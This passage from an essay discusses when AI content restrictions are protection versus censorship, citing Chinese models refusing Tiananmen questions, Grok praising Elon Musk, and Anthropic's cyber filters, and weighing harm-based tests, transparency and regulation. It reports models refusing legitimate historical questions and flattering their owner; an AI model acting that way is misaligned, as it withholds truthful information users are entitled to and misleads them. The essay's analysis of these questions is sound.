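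The hardest cases involve political content. Rescorla mentions that some Chinese models refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The models' designers may see this as undesirable content to filter out, while critics and historians see censorship of the truth. Rescorla lists these refusals among the risks from malicious providers, alongside a period when Grok effusively praised Elon Musk, but treats a refusal to explain nerve agents as a defence against malicious users. A provider could use the same training and filters for either kind of refusal, so an engineer who inspected only the mechanism couldn't tell protection from censorship.

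It helps to ask who would be hurt without the restriction, and how. Without restrictions on ransomware, a hospital could lose access to its records. A censor who blocks discussion of Tiananmen would have to cite something like "public order" rather than a person who would be hurt. This test works for the clearest cases, but it would not have settled the dispute over language model development, where everyone is a possible victim and the danger is uncertain. In such cases a provider should at least tell customers when it blocks them, publish its rules and let outsiders test them. Anthropic now does much of this for its cyber filters.

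Rules set by a legislature could have a better mandate than rules set by a provider. Banks check their customers for money laundering to protect other people, and few question their right to do so because the law requires it. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models, which would also stop customers from avoiding safeguards by switching to another provider that the law covers. But governments can also require censorship, which is largely why Chinese providers avoid the subject of Tiananmen. A law meant to protect third parties would therefore have to define the harms it covers narrowly enough that a government couldn't easily extend it to criticism of itself.
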